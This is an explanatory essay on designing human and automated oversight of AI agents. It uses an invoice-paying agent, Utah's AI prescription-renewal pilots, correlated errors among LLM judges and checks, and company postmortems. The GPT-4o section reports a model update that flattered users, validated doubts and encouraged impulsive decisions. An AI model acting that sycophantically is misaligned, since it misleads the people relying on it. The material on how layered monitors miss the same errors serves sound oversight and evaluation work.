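The invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a day under sampled review. If the company moved all of them to approval, the reviews would cost $30,000 a day. The value of those reviews depends heavily on the kind of invoice, even if clerks catch every mistake:

| Kind of invoice | Cost of reviewing all of them | Wrong payments prevented | Cost for each one prevented |
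|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | $29,400 | 30 | $980 |
| Close match to a paid invoice | $360 | 48 | $7.50 |
| Bank details recently changed | $240 | 22 | $10.91 |

An ordinary mistake on a routine invoice costs about $60, so it isn't worth spending $980 to prevent one. The company should keep routine invoices under sampled review and require approval for the other two classes, which costs $600 a day. In every class, the confidence gate still sends doubtful drafts to a clerk.

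A formula from Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, shows how inefficient it is to spread reviews evenly. If an agent gets a share s of its outputs right, reviewers catch a share c of the errors they see, and the target accuracy is t, then they must review at least

(t − s) / ((1 − s) × c)

of the outputs. Suppose the company wants 99.5 percent of payments to be right, the agent manages 99 percent, and clerks catch 80 percent of errors. They would have to review 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.8), or 62.5 percent, which is 6,250 payments a day. If they reviewed only the 200 risky payments, they would catch 56 of the 70 errors there. That would leave 44 wrong payments in 10,000, which also meets the target.

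Code has to be able to assign each case to a class before the agent acts, for example by comparing an invoice with past payments or looking up when a supplier's bank details last changed. A class such as "invoices the agent finds unusual" would be only as reliable as the agent.

### Evidence for a promotion

If 250 cases contain no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2 percent by the rule of three. With 1,000 error-free cases, it is about 0.3 percent. At those bounds, the 9,800 routine payments could include up to about 118 and 29 errors a day, respectively.

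The cases have to come from the class that the company wants to promote. A random sample of 250 from all traffic would include about three near-duplicates and two payments to changed accounts. The agent could get all five wrong and still agree with the clerks 98 percent of the time. Even if it handled the three near-duplicates correctly, its true error rate on near-duplicates could be as high as 63 percent. At 120 near-duplicates a day, the company could collect 250 in just over two days. Collecting 250 of a kind of invoice that arrived once a week would take nearly five years, so that kind should probably keep requiring approval.

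Requiring a perfect record would be too strict for minor mistakes. An agent that gets 0.3 percent of routine invoices wrong has only about a 5 percent chance of handling 1,000 without an error. The company can instead set the tolerance by severity. As with the confidence threshold, the highest acceptable error rate is the $3 cost of a review divided by the cost of the mistake:

| Mistake | Cost | Highest acceptable rate | Evidence needed |
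|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery charge | $60 | 5% | At most 6 in 250 cases |
| Duplicate payment, never recovered | $1,240 | 0.24% | None in about 1,240 cases |
| Payment to a fraudster, never recovered | $20,000 | 0.015% | None in about 20,000 cases |

The fraud figure is also invented. At 80 payments a day to recently changed accounts, the company would need 250 days to collect 20,000 cases. It would do better to keep requiring approval for these payments and have a clerk phone the supplier.

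Stress tests can block a promotion, but they seldom provide enough cases to justify one. In the test of altered invoice numbers and pressure from the supplier, the agent wrongly approved 17.5 percent of invoices across the four versions but 45 percent in the worst version. The company should judge the agent on the worst version. Even if the agent had made no mistakes on the 20 invoices in that version, the upper bound on its wrong-approval rate would be about 14 percent.

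The company should also count the agent's mistakes before anyone corrects them. Suppose clerks review every payment and catch 90 of the 100 wrong ones, so only 0.1 percent of completed payments are wrong. If a manager promoted the agent based on that figure and removed the clerks, the error rate would rise tenfold. Azevedo calls this problem *masking*. In one of his examples, an agent with 67 percent accuracy appears to have 90 percent because reviewers catch 70 percent of its errors. The effect follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on Azevedo's evidence, which comes from theory and mostly synthetic simulations.

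### When to demote

A promotion needs hundreds of cases, but a single event can justify a demotion:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The model, prompt or tools change | Rerun the saved tests, return to approval and start the count again |
| One severe mistake, such as a payment to a fraudster | Return that class to approval at once |
| Minor mistakes exceed a set limit | Review every payment in that class until staff find the cause |
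| A new kind of invoice appears | Treat it as a separate class and start in shadow mode |

The count restarts after a model change because a thousand clean cases from the old model don't bound the new one's error rate. For a small prompt change, a company might reasonably accept a shorter approval period if the saved tests all pass.

The limit for minor mistakes has to allow for chance. Suppose staff check 250 routine payments a day, and the company demotes the class if they find four or more errors. At the usual error rate of 0.3 percent, that would happen by chance on about one day in 140. If the rate jumped to 2 percent, the rule would have about a 75 percent chance of triggering on the first day.

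### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried a similar set of levels on real patients. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the system under a temporary waiver of state rules. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which has signatures from October 2025 even though its title calls it a draft.

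The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is one of about 190 listed drugs. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. Software then checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. The AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent health changes. It escalates cases that are clinically complex, contain conflicting information or show signs of complications, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. An LLM judge reviews every conversation.

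Doctronic gains autonomy in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The phases match the top three autonomy levels, with no shadow mode before them. In its application, Doctronic cited a comparison with clinicians on 500 urgent-care visits, in which the treatment plans matched 99.2 percent of the time, but urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article by the health policy professor Michelle Mello, describes the pre-launch evidence as limited.

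The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. It also doesn't require Doctronic to return to an earlier phase after an update, although the state can end the pilot at any time. Mello warned that a vendor might make significant changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

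Utah set firmer rules for a later pilot with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. According to a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet, passing requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second, which would put the upper bounds on the true disagreement rate at about 3.6 and 1.6 percent. The system must also hand over to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania.

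### What the 250 cases count

The signed agreement defines the physician-review threshold by number of patients, and Mello describes it the same way. But a state spokesperson told MedPage Today that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions "of each medication class", according to a copy of the article in Awesome Capital's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026). Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) had reported the same rule in January, citing Politico. The state's AI office can amend Doctronic's plan in writing, so it may have adopted the stricter rule after signing.

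The two rules provide very different evidence. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would require at least 2,250 reviews. Reviewing 250 patients in total could leave some classes almost untested. If only five of those patients took a blood thinner and all five renewals were sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45 percent.

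Even these classes are broad. The cardiovascular class grouped flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, with common blood pressure tablets. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide and setting separate rules for other drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding and send the case to a physician if any answer was positive. Patients on these drugs would also need recent laboratory results and regular visits to a physician. The AI could never renew a short course of steroids by itself.

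The same memorandum describes the original list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Its own proposals require laboratory tests for blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, so the original exclusions were probably too narrow.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The published percentages work out as follows:

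| Outcome | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 65.5% |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI | 4.3% |
| Neither physician agreed with the renewal | 2.2% |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 19.3% |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it too cautious | 8.7% |

Reports of the pilot give physician agreement as either 91 or 97 percent. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. A second physician then reviewed the other 9 percent and agreed with the AI on about two-thirds of them. The 97 percent figure includes every renewal that at least one of the two physicians considered appropriate.

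The second review could raise the agreement figure but could not lower it, because no second physician checked the renewals the first had approved. If second physicians had questioned 9 percent of those too, both physicians would have approved only about 83 percent of the AI's recommendations. The 91 percent figure is therefore the fairer measure of agreement with a single reviewer. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98 percent pass mark.

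Some disagreement among doctors is normal. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That suggests the AI's decisions were within the usual range of medical opinion, but it does not show that they were correct.

The results also give a rough sensitivity for the AI's escalations. If the first physician was always right, 25.8 percent of all requests needed more information or a doctor's attention. The AI escalated 19.3 percent of all requests, so its sensitivity was about 75 percent. If only the renewals that both physicians questioned were mistakes, its sensitivity was about 90 percent. Both estimates are uncertain because press reports give no case numbers and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

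About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

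Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because some escalations were too cautious. Tuning would increase coverage, but it could let through more renewals that need a doctor. It would also change the behaviour that physicians had been checking, so it should restart the count of reviewed cases.

### The medical board's objection

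On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, since a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the treatment.

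State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Physician approval is a good defence of the first phase, but the board's clinical objection applies mainly to the later phases, when patients may receive drugs before a doctor has reviewed the renewal. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and formed a working group with the board.

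The case for continuing the pilot rests partly on what happens without the AI. The May memorandum cites estimates that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medication as prescribed. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation. But according to the memorandum, a patient's full medical record matters most for long-term illness, the pilot's main subject. The state chose to encourage patients to share their records rather than require it.

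Physicians were still reviewing every refill on 6 July, and Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by 9 October the state's experiment had grown to include pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic's original 12-month term ran until late October and could be extended once by up to a year.

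### How much human review catches

Approval protects patients or money only if reviewers notice mistakes. They may miss them because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. They can also start approving by habit, particularly when nearly everything they see is correct. A clerk who had to approve every routine payment would see about one wrong draft in 327.

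Even without AI, doctors can approve refills by habit. The May memorandum describes ordinary practices in which a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each one, though it notes that precise national data are limited. Physician review of an AI's renewals may therefore be less thorough than it sounds.

Reviewers can also miss a mistake because they lack the information to see it. In the Utah pilot, physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask about a new drug, the physician might have no reason to suspect an interaction. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in the result. A stronger test would have independent physicians interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's recommendation.

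The invoice company can measure how often its clerks catch mistakes by adding drafts it knows are wrong to the approval queue, with software that blocks their payment. If clerks catch 35 of 50, their sensitivity is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 55 to 82 percent. Missed mistakes also weaken the evidence for promoting the system. If clerks approve 250 payments without finding a mistake but would notice only 70 percent of mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.2 to about 1.7 percent.

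Requiring approval only for the risky classes may also help clerks stay alert. They would review 200 payments a day instead of 10,000, and about one in three of those 200 would be wrong.

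## What the layers catch together, and what passes them all

Together, the deterministic checks and the confidence gate stop 400 of the invoice agent's 500 wrong drafts each day only if the gate catches 60 percent of the errors that the checks miss. If the two layers miss many of the same errors, more than 100 wrong payments go out each day.

### How overlap changes the total

Suppose the gate would flag 300 of the 500 wrong drafts if it received them all. If its mistakes are independent of the checks' mistakes, it flags 60 percent of the drafts that the checks miss, and 100 still go out. But the gate may mostly flag the same drafts as the checks:

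| | Gate flags | Gate misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks flag | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Checks miss | 75 | 175 | 250 |
| **Total** | **300** | **200** | **500** |

The gate's overall sensitivity is still 60 percent, but it catches only 30 percent of the drafts that the checks missed, so 175 wrong payments go out. Given only the two overall sensitivities, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 200. It would be 0 if the gate flagged every draft the checks missed, and 200 if the gate flagged all 250 drafts the checks caught and only 50 of those they missed.

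If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that the two layers miss, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

If the first layer misses 50 percent of errors (m₁ = 0.5) and the second misses 40 percent (m₂ = 0.4), then 20 percent of errors get past both layers when their misses are independent (φ = 0). In the table, the misses are correlated (φ is about 0.61), and 35 percent of errors get past both.

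### Why each extra layer catches less

Errors that survive one layer tend to be the ones that are hard to catch. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong drafts each have a 10 percent chance of passing any one check, and the other 50 have a 50 percent chance. The first check passes 5 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones, so it catches 70 percent. A second check with the same pass rates passes about 13 of those 30, so it catches 57 percent.

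Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Let α be the chance that a particular wrong answer passes one check, and let m_k be the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers. If a share p of the answers is right to begin with, and the checks never reject a right answer, then the share of right answers among those that pass k checks is

p / (p + (1 − p) × m_k)

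In Han's worked example, half the answers are wrong at the start, and each check passes 30 percent of wrong answers on average. The last column is based on an assumed correlation of 0.3 between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those passed, if independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
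| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Some errors may pass every check of a given kind. If such checks could not detect a tenth of the wrong answers in this example, at least 9 percent of the answers that passed would be wrong, however many such checks the company added. Han's results come from mathematics and simulated data, so they do not establish how large the correlation is in real systems, but they show why a company should prefer a new kind of check, such as one that uses different evidence, to more checks of the same kind.

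### Where shared mistakes come from

One cause is using the same model to write an answer and check it. *QED* (2026), a system that writes mathematical proofs, first had one model write each proof and check it in a separate call, but the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. Han cites research by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 percent of the errors in their own answers, although they caught the same errors when the text came from elsewhere. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that even when a different model does the checking, the benefit shrinks as the two models' answers become more alike.

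Layers can also rely on the same bad evidence. If software misreads a digit on a scanned invoice, the agent, the gate and the judge may all work from the wrong amount. Giving the judge the original scan might fix this, but changing the judge's model would not.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on reasoning that contained omissions, contradictions or invented facts, and both found omissions hardest to detect. A clerk who reviews the LLM judge's work may therefore overlook the same missing document as the judge.

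The layers can also miss the same errors because the same team designs them. If nobody on the team has thought of replacement invoices, the coded rules, the judge's criteria and the stress tests will probably all leave them out. Even separate human reviewers may be less independent than they used to be. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same scientific paper now overlap more in both content and wording. The overlap also rose between reviews that a detector did not flag as machine-written, and the study does not establish how much of the increase comes from language models.

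### How alike language models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A better judge from another provider may therefore be less independent than a company expects.

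If a judge and the model it grades make the same mistake, the judge marks the answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent votes a panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families is worth. The judges classified how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of runs in a stress test also applies to judges, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even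 an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and the 94 percent expected from independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9 percent of the time. The human labellers disagreed on many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on a separate test of preferences between chat answers, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes.

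### Measuring the overlap

A company can also use the known errors it plants to test its clerks, called *seeded faults*, to measure overlap if it records which layers flag each one. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in research manuscripts, such as a figure in the abstract that contradicted the results, and recorded which ones LLM reviewers noticed. In the invoice example, every layer has to assess every planted draft, including those an earlier layer has flagged, or the company cannot fill in the top row of the overlap table.

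The most useful figure is the share of one layer's misses that the next layer catches. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) reports this figure for software that turns written problems into mathematical models. Some planted faults left the final answer unchanged, so comparing answers could not reveal them. A second set of tests, which examined how each model responded to changed inputs, caught 40.4 percent of these faults.

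Planted faults may be easier to find than the system's own errors, so Han recommends measuring overlap on real errors. Running the same check twice on each known error is enough to estimate the correlation between runs. If a judge passes 30 percent of errors on each run and 15.3 percent on both, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3.

Another method is to remove one layer at a time. In the overlap table, 175 wrong payments go out with both layers in place, 250 without the gate, and 200 without the checks. The gate therefore prevents 75 wrong payments that the checks would not, while the checks prevent only 25 that the gate would not. A dashboard that counted what each layer stopped in sequence would show 250 for the checks and 75 for the gate, which would greatly overstate how many more wrong payments would go out if the company removed the checks.

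These methods only cover errors the company already knows about. To estimate how many errors nobody has found, it can use *capture–recapture*, a method from wildlife biology. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen used it for fish in 1896 and Lincoln for waterfowl in 1930. Software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate the faults left after an inspection, as *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* recounts.

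Suppose two clerks separately review the same 2,000 payments. One finds 12 mistakes, the other finds 15, and 9 are on both lists. The second clerk found 9 of the first clerk's 12, or 75 percent. If that clerk also found 75 percent of all the mistakes, the total is 15/0.75, or 20. In general,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each clerk found and m is the number both found. The clerks found 18 different mistakes between them, so they probably missed about 2. A common variant, Chapman's formula, works better with small numbers and gives (13 × 16 / 10) − 1, or 19.8.

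The estimate assumes that the clerks work independently and that every mistake is equally easy to find. If the batch also contained 10 altered duplicates that neither clerk could recognise, the estimate would still be 20 when the true total was 30. If one clerk concentrated on amounts and the other on account numbers, their lists would barely overlap and the estimate would be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that false findings also inflate the estimate. If the second clerk also listed three correct payments as mistakes, the estimate would rise to 12 × 18 / 9, or 24.

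### Order, cost and false alarms

If each layer would give the same verdict in any position, reordering the layers would change the cost but not which errors get through. Ordinary code costs almost nothing to run. In the invoice example, an LLM judge costs roughly $0.002 a payment and a clerk costs $3. The cheap layers should therefore come first, so that clerks review only the payments those layers flag.

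How long a system can take to respond limits which layers can run before it acts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 66 percent of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond. That is enough time for a judge to grade an output before the system acts on it, but a voice agent that has to answer at the speed of conversation may not have enough.

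Each layer adds false alarms. Suppose three layers, each with a specificity of 95 percent, all check the 9,900 correct payments. If their false alarms are independent, only 0.95³, or 86 percent, of these payments pass all three. Clerks then review about 1,410 correct payments a day, which costs more than $4,200. If the layers all flagged the same correct payments, there would be only 495 false alarms. Overlap between layers therefore reduces false alarms, but it also lets more errors through.

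In systems that discard a rejected answer and try again, extra checks can make the answers less accurate. Han gives an example in which each check accepts, on average, 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The first checks help, but after enough checks, most of the surviving answers are wrong. This happens when some wrong answers almost always pass and right answers pass less reliably.

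Overlap also affects whether a layer is worth its cost. If the company graded every payment with its judge before sending the money, the judge would flag 495 correct payments a day. Each review costs $3 and each mistake costs $60, so the judge would have to catch at least 27 of the 100 wrong payments that reach it to save more than it costs. The invoice judge catches 80. A judge that missed most of the same errors as the gate and caught only 20 would cost about $1,545 a day in reviews and prevent $1,200 of losses.

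### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had passed several layers of review. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that prepared tests generally looked good and that the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

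One layer had therefore produced a warning, but the company gave more weight to the others. The A/B tests were also less independent than they appeared, because one of their measures was thumbs-up ratings from users, which the model had partly been trained to earn. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would tend to score well in both training and the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

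The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. Tests of single changes can miss this kind of interaction.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the release. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

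### Faults that passed Anthropic's tests

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

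Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not reveal the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score may barely change. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August.

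The routing bug shows why an average can miss a fault that some users keep noticing. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A test that sent 200 requests through the live service would have hit the wrong servers once or twice in the early weeks and about 32 times in the worst hour. But once a user's request went to the wrong server, each follow-up was likely to go there too.

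In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters. A deterministic check can find these with little compute, whereas they might lower a benchmark score only slightly.

More problems followed in 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

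| Change | In effect | Result of testing before release | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality and much faster responses | User complaints |
| Deleting old reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found | User complaints, then more than a week of investigation |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | No fault found in several weeks | A broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop |

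The tests did detect the effect of the first change. Anthropic judged the loss of quality acceptable, and users disagreed.

The second change is the clearest example of several layers missing the same bug. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but the bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, so the agent gradually lost the reasons for its actions. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. When Anthropic later reran its automated code review with all the relevant code, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

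Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as customers. It will also run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and it will more gradually release changes that could reduce quality.

In each of these cases, the company wrote its own account after a failure. The accounts do not report how many bad updates the same layers stopped, so nobody can use them to calculate how well the layers work overall.

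### What teams do in practice

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74 percent used human review, 52 percent used an LLM judge and 42 percent used coded rules. Because so few people answered, the 95 percent confidence interval for human review is wide, from about 55 to 88 percent. The sample also over-represents people in the researchers' professional networks.

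Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. In some teams, the judge gave each response a confidence score, experts reviewed the responses with low scores, and staff checked a random sample of those with high scores. This resembles the invoice company's design, except that the judge also supplies the confidence score. If the judge approves a bad response with high confidence, staff can catch the error only if the response is in the random sample.

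Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with known answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some teams could not quickly tell whether an output was right. With an AI agent for insurance, for example, feedback came only later, through consequences such as financial losses. Most teams managed this risk by limiting what their agents could do, and 68 percent of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

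*Results-Actionability Gap*, based on interviews with 19 practitioners in early 2025, found that teams often collected evaluation results they could not act on. They could see that an answer was bad but not whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused it. The paper also cites a survey at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, in which teams spent 76.6 percent of their testing effort on manual tests and only 36.3 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms. It defends "vibe checks", in which experienced people try a product and judge how it feels, as a reasonable response to unpredictable systems. The GPT-4o testers' unease supports that view, although one case does not show how often such impressions are right.

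Anthropic's January 2026 guide to agent evaluation recommends a more systematic approach, which can begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. The tasks should include cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not. The guide recommends coded graders where possible and model graders where flexibility is needed. Tasks the agent has learned to pass can then become regression tests, with a pass rate that should stay close to 100 percent.

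The guide also warns that test runs sharing an environment can fail together, for example when it has too little memory. It describes the weaknesses of each method. Monitoring finds problems only after they reach users, and user feedback is sparse and leans towards severe problems. The guide gives Claude Code as an example of a product that combines evaluations with monitoring, A/B tests and user research. The faulty changes to Claude Code came two to three months later, so even a team that follows this advice can release a serious fault.

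### Comparing several layers with one

Pan and colleagues recorded which methods teams used, but not whether teams that combined several had fewer failures. Rao and Callison-Burch compared combinations more directly, although only on benchmarks with human labels. They simulated two-stage graders in which a cheap decision model graded the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to an LLM judge. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the best combination was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive judges did not increase the gain, and the main benefit was lower cost. Both stages were language models, so the result is weak evidence about combining a model with coded rules or bank records.

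The invoice company could test its layers on real payments. It could have the judge check a random half of its invoices before payment, process the other half as it does now, and have clerks audit 2,000 payments from each half. If the judge works as well as expected, the clerks should find about 4 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. The audit would cost $12,000, about as much as the judge would save in four days if the company used it on every payment.
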